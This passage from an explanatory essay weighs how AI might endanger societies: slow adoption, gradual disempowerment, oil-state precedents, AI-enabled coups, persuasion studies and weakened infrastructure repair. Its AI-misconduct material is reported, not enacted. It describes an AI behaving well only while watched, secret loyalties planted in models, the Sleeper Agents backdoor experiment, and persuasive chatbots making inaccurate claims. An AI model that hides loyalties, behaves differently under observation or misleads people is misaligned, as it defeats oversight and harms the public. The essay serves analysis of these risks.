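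The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. They also argue that an AI would have to work reliably in less important jobs before anyone gave it a critical one, so a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would probably have failed in smaller ways first.

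CAISO's cautious trials fit this account well, and Amazon's experience fits it partly. Amazon let an AI tool change a live system before it had made review mandatory, but the system was minor and the company tightened its rules afterwards.

The weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that an AI's good performance in ordinary conditions may reveal little about how it would perform in rare ones. Suppose an AI runs part of a grid for 1,000 days without a serious error. By the rule of three, the chance of such an error could still be as high as 0.3 per cent a day, or about one a year. If none of those days brought a storm like the one in Texas in 2021, the trial provides almost no evidence about how the AI would handle one. An AI that behaved well only while people were watching it closely could also pass the trial.

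## Could AI endanger societies through politics instead of breakdown?

The argument's second premise is that societies collapse mainly for political reasons. If so, a record of survivable blackouts can't show that AI is safe. The proposed causes of past collapses are costly government, rivalry within the elite and rule by the few, and AI could affect all of these without any machine breaking down.

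Turchin's formula for political stress, which multiplies popular distress, elite rivalry and the weakness of state finances, gives a rough idea of how AI could destabilise a society. Suppose AI puts many people out of work, leaves ambitious graduates without the careers they expected, and reduces income tax revenue. If each of the three factors rises by a quarter, stress nearly doubles (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). If the government instead taxes AI profits enough to halve the weakness of its finances, while the other two factors still rise by a quarter, stress falls by about a fifth (1.25 × 1.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78). These inputs are invented, but they show that AI could raise or lower political stress, depending partly on who gets the money.

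### Losing influence while everything works

The fullest version of the political argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They don't assume that any AI rebels or breaks down. Their argument has six steps:

1. Governments, economies and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence them partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
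3. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, so votes, purchases and strikes all count for less.
4. Where an institution already gains from harming people, AI helps it to pursue those gains more effectively.
5. The loss of influence spreads. A company with more economic power can lobby for laws that make it more powerful still.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or change outcomes, and may be unable to secure even what they need to live.

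The argument depends mostly on the third step. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 60 of them from taxes on wages. A general strike that halves wages costs it 30 units, so it has good reason to negotiate. If AI companies later supply 90 of the 100 units and wage taxes supply the other 10, the same strike costs it only 5. People still have the right to strike, but the government can afford to wait instead of negotiating.

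Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. They published a shorter version, *Position* (2025), as a position paper, a format used more for arguments than experimental results.

The scale of harm doesn't cover this outcome, because it measures lost services, deaths and lost complexity. A country could keep its power grid, courts and long-distance trade and still stop responding to its people. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have no realistic way to regain it. They point out that handing decisions to AI isn't enough, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement.

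### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already raise most of their money from oil and gas instead of taxing their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, because this kind of income is known as rent. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a precedent, but their only source is a book from 1987 and they cite no data.

Michael Ross (2001) tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. Low taxes and generous spending seemed to reduce the demand for democracy, and oil also paid for larger security forces.

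However, oil countries may differ from others in ways that Ross could not measure. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo partly avoided this problem by following the same countries over time, some from 1800. They found no general tendency for governments to become more authoritarian as their oil income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the data and found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980, after many governments had taken control of oil profits from foreign companies.

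The evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power is therefore better than the evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Today's democracies might survive AI in the same way, but Norwegians still do most of their country's work, pay income tax and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a government that could manage without its citizens' work, taxes or military service, and no oil state has been in that position.

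### Could a small group seize power?

Anyone who tries to seize a country by force usually needs thousands of people to cooperate. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) covers 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference partly to the larger number of people who join peaceful campaigns, which makes soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

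Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a system that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to a model that plans and hacks far better than anyone else's.

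There is some experimental evidence that developers could hide a loyalty in a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But inserting a flaw on cue is much simpler than helping with a coup for months without anyone noticing.

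The plotters would also need machines that can control a street or arrest a minister. Without such machines, they would have to rely on human soldiers, who can refuse orders. A fully automated coup is therefore a concern about future AI, though a leader could use today's AI to identify officers who are likely to disobey.

### Can AI change people's minds?

Governments depend on what people believe as well as on what they do. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate a topic online with another person or with OpenAI's GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, its odds of increasing the opponent's agreement with its side were 81 per cent higher than a human debater's (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 161 per cent). If a human succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would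 succeed 64 per cent of the time. Without these facts, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), found that using personal facts hardly made the models more persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade, and telling it to fill its answers with information, had much larger effects. The most persuasive set-up moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but nearly 30 per cent of its checkable claims were inaccurate. In follow-ups a month later, more than a third of the effect on opinions remained.

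People are harder to persuade about a candidate they already know well. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points.

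These experiments are good evidence that AI can change opinions, but weak evidence that it could decide who governs. The participants had agreed to hold a political conversation, which most voters avoid. If a campaign could get only one voter in 50 to talk to its chatbot, even a 16-point effect would move average opinion by about 0.3 points. Rival campaigns would probably use chatbots too.

False beliefs can also do damage without changing anyone's politics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who believed a convincing rumour about food supplies might empty the shops during a blackout, though none of these experiments tested that.

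### Kemp's "Silicon Goliath"

Wismayer reports that Kemp thinks today's world meets all three of his conditions for a few people to dominate the rest. Data is now among the goods that are easy to seize, a few people can monopolise autonomous drones as well as nuclear warheads, and mass surveillance makes it harder to escape. One future he considers plausible is a "Silicon Goliath", in which rule by algorithm destroys democracy and freedom.

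Kemp thinks AI could be dangerous without turning on humanity. El Podcast's summary of an interview with him, *From Rome to Right Now*, calls AI "an accelerant" of arms races and surveillance. *History is best told as a story of organized crime* (Parr, 2025) reports that Kemp counts AI among the dangers that a few powerful groups produce.

AI fits some of Kemp's three conditions better than others. Data differs from the grain that rulers seized, because people still have their data after a company copies it. Large data centres are a closer match, because they are expensive, easy to find and easy to guard. Small drones are harder to monopolise than bronze swords were, because rebels can afford them.

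His theory also implies that growing inequality should make an AI-run state fragile, but that surveillance could help its rulers stop the kind of rebellions that ended earlier states. The historical record doesn't show which effect would be stronger, because no ancient ruler could watch everyone at once.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. All their feedback loops make things worse, whereas in real societies people also organise against changes they dislike. They may do so before a technology arrives, in response to what they expect it to do. Amodei's call for slower AI development is one example.

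Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that people might notice what was happening, but doubt that noticing would be enough. A company or government that limits its use of AI risks falling behind rivals that don't. People normally use one institution to correct another, as when voters get a government to regulate companies, but this stops working if AI weakens their influence over both.

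Jedlička himself expects that the approach of advanced AI could cause a sudden break in social life, a "social singularity", and that major conflict may accompany it. Resistance could therefore prevent a slow loss of influence and still bring down a state.

Another objection is that earlier machines did not deprive voters of influence. When power looms spread through Britain in the early nineteenth century, most men couldn't vote, but by 1918 almost all of them could. Factories needed many workers, who could strike. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, whereas AI might do almost everything. This reply is reasonable only if AI gets that far. If a few essential jobs still require people, those workers will keep a good deal of power.

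Pensioners also don't fit the theory well. They do little paid work and can't usefully strike, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. This suggests that votes give people some power even without economic power. But pensioners also have allies with economic power, because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI replaced most workers, the displaced workers might have no such allies.

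The theory is hard to test in advance. As long as people keep their influence, its defenders can say that AI hasn't yet replaced enough labour. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy. These would show how far AI had replaced labour, but not whether people had lost influence as a result. To test that, researchers would have to check whether governments that depend less on taxing wages respond less to voters. The oil studies come closest to such a test, but they only partly support the theory.

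### Weak institutions and slow repairs

Political decay could also make a technical failure more dangerous. Jedlička summarises a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms from AI build up until society can no longer absorb a shock. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes how small disruptions could weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Kemp's theory centres on inequality, but in taz's *Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen* he also lists losing industrial infrastructure to a cyberattack or solar flare as a possible kind of collapse.

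Weak institutions can lengthen restoration time and shorten reserve time together. Suppose a damaged grid needs 20,000 days of skilled work, and people have seven days of food. A well-run country assigns 2,000 workers and finishes in 10 days. If deliveries cover half of what people eat, the food lasts

7 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 14 days

and power returns in time. Now suppose years of bad government have halved the workforce and cut deliveries to a fifth of what people need. The repair takes 20 days, but the food lasts only

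7 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 8.75 days

The same damage now leaves people with a fifth of their normal food for more than 11 days.

Cuba and Venezuela, where the state decayed before the grid collapsed, fit this pattern. So does broader evidence on disasters. Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with better institutions. However, it didn't measure repair times, and such countries also tend to be richer, so it is hard to separate the effect of institutions from that of wealth.

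It is less clear that AI would slow repairs. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, institutions stop serving people but remain competent, and a government with capable AI might restore a grid faster than any government can today. It would struggle mainly if the AI itself failed and the engineers who could have taken over had left years before.

Even a fast repair might not help everyone. Cuban officials briefly restored electricity to one group of protesters, but a government that didn't need its people's work, taxes or loyalty would have less reason to respond to protests. After a blackout, it might leave homes until last, after data centres. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that infrastructure serving human needs could be neglected in an economy that no longer depends on people.
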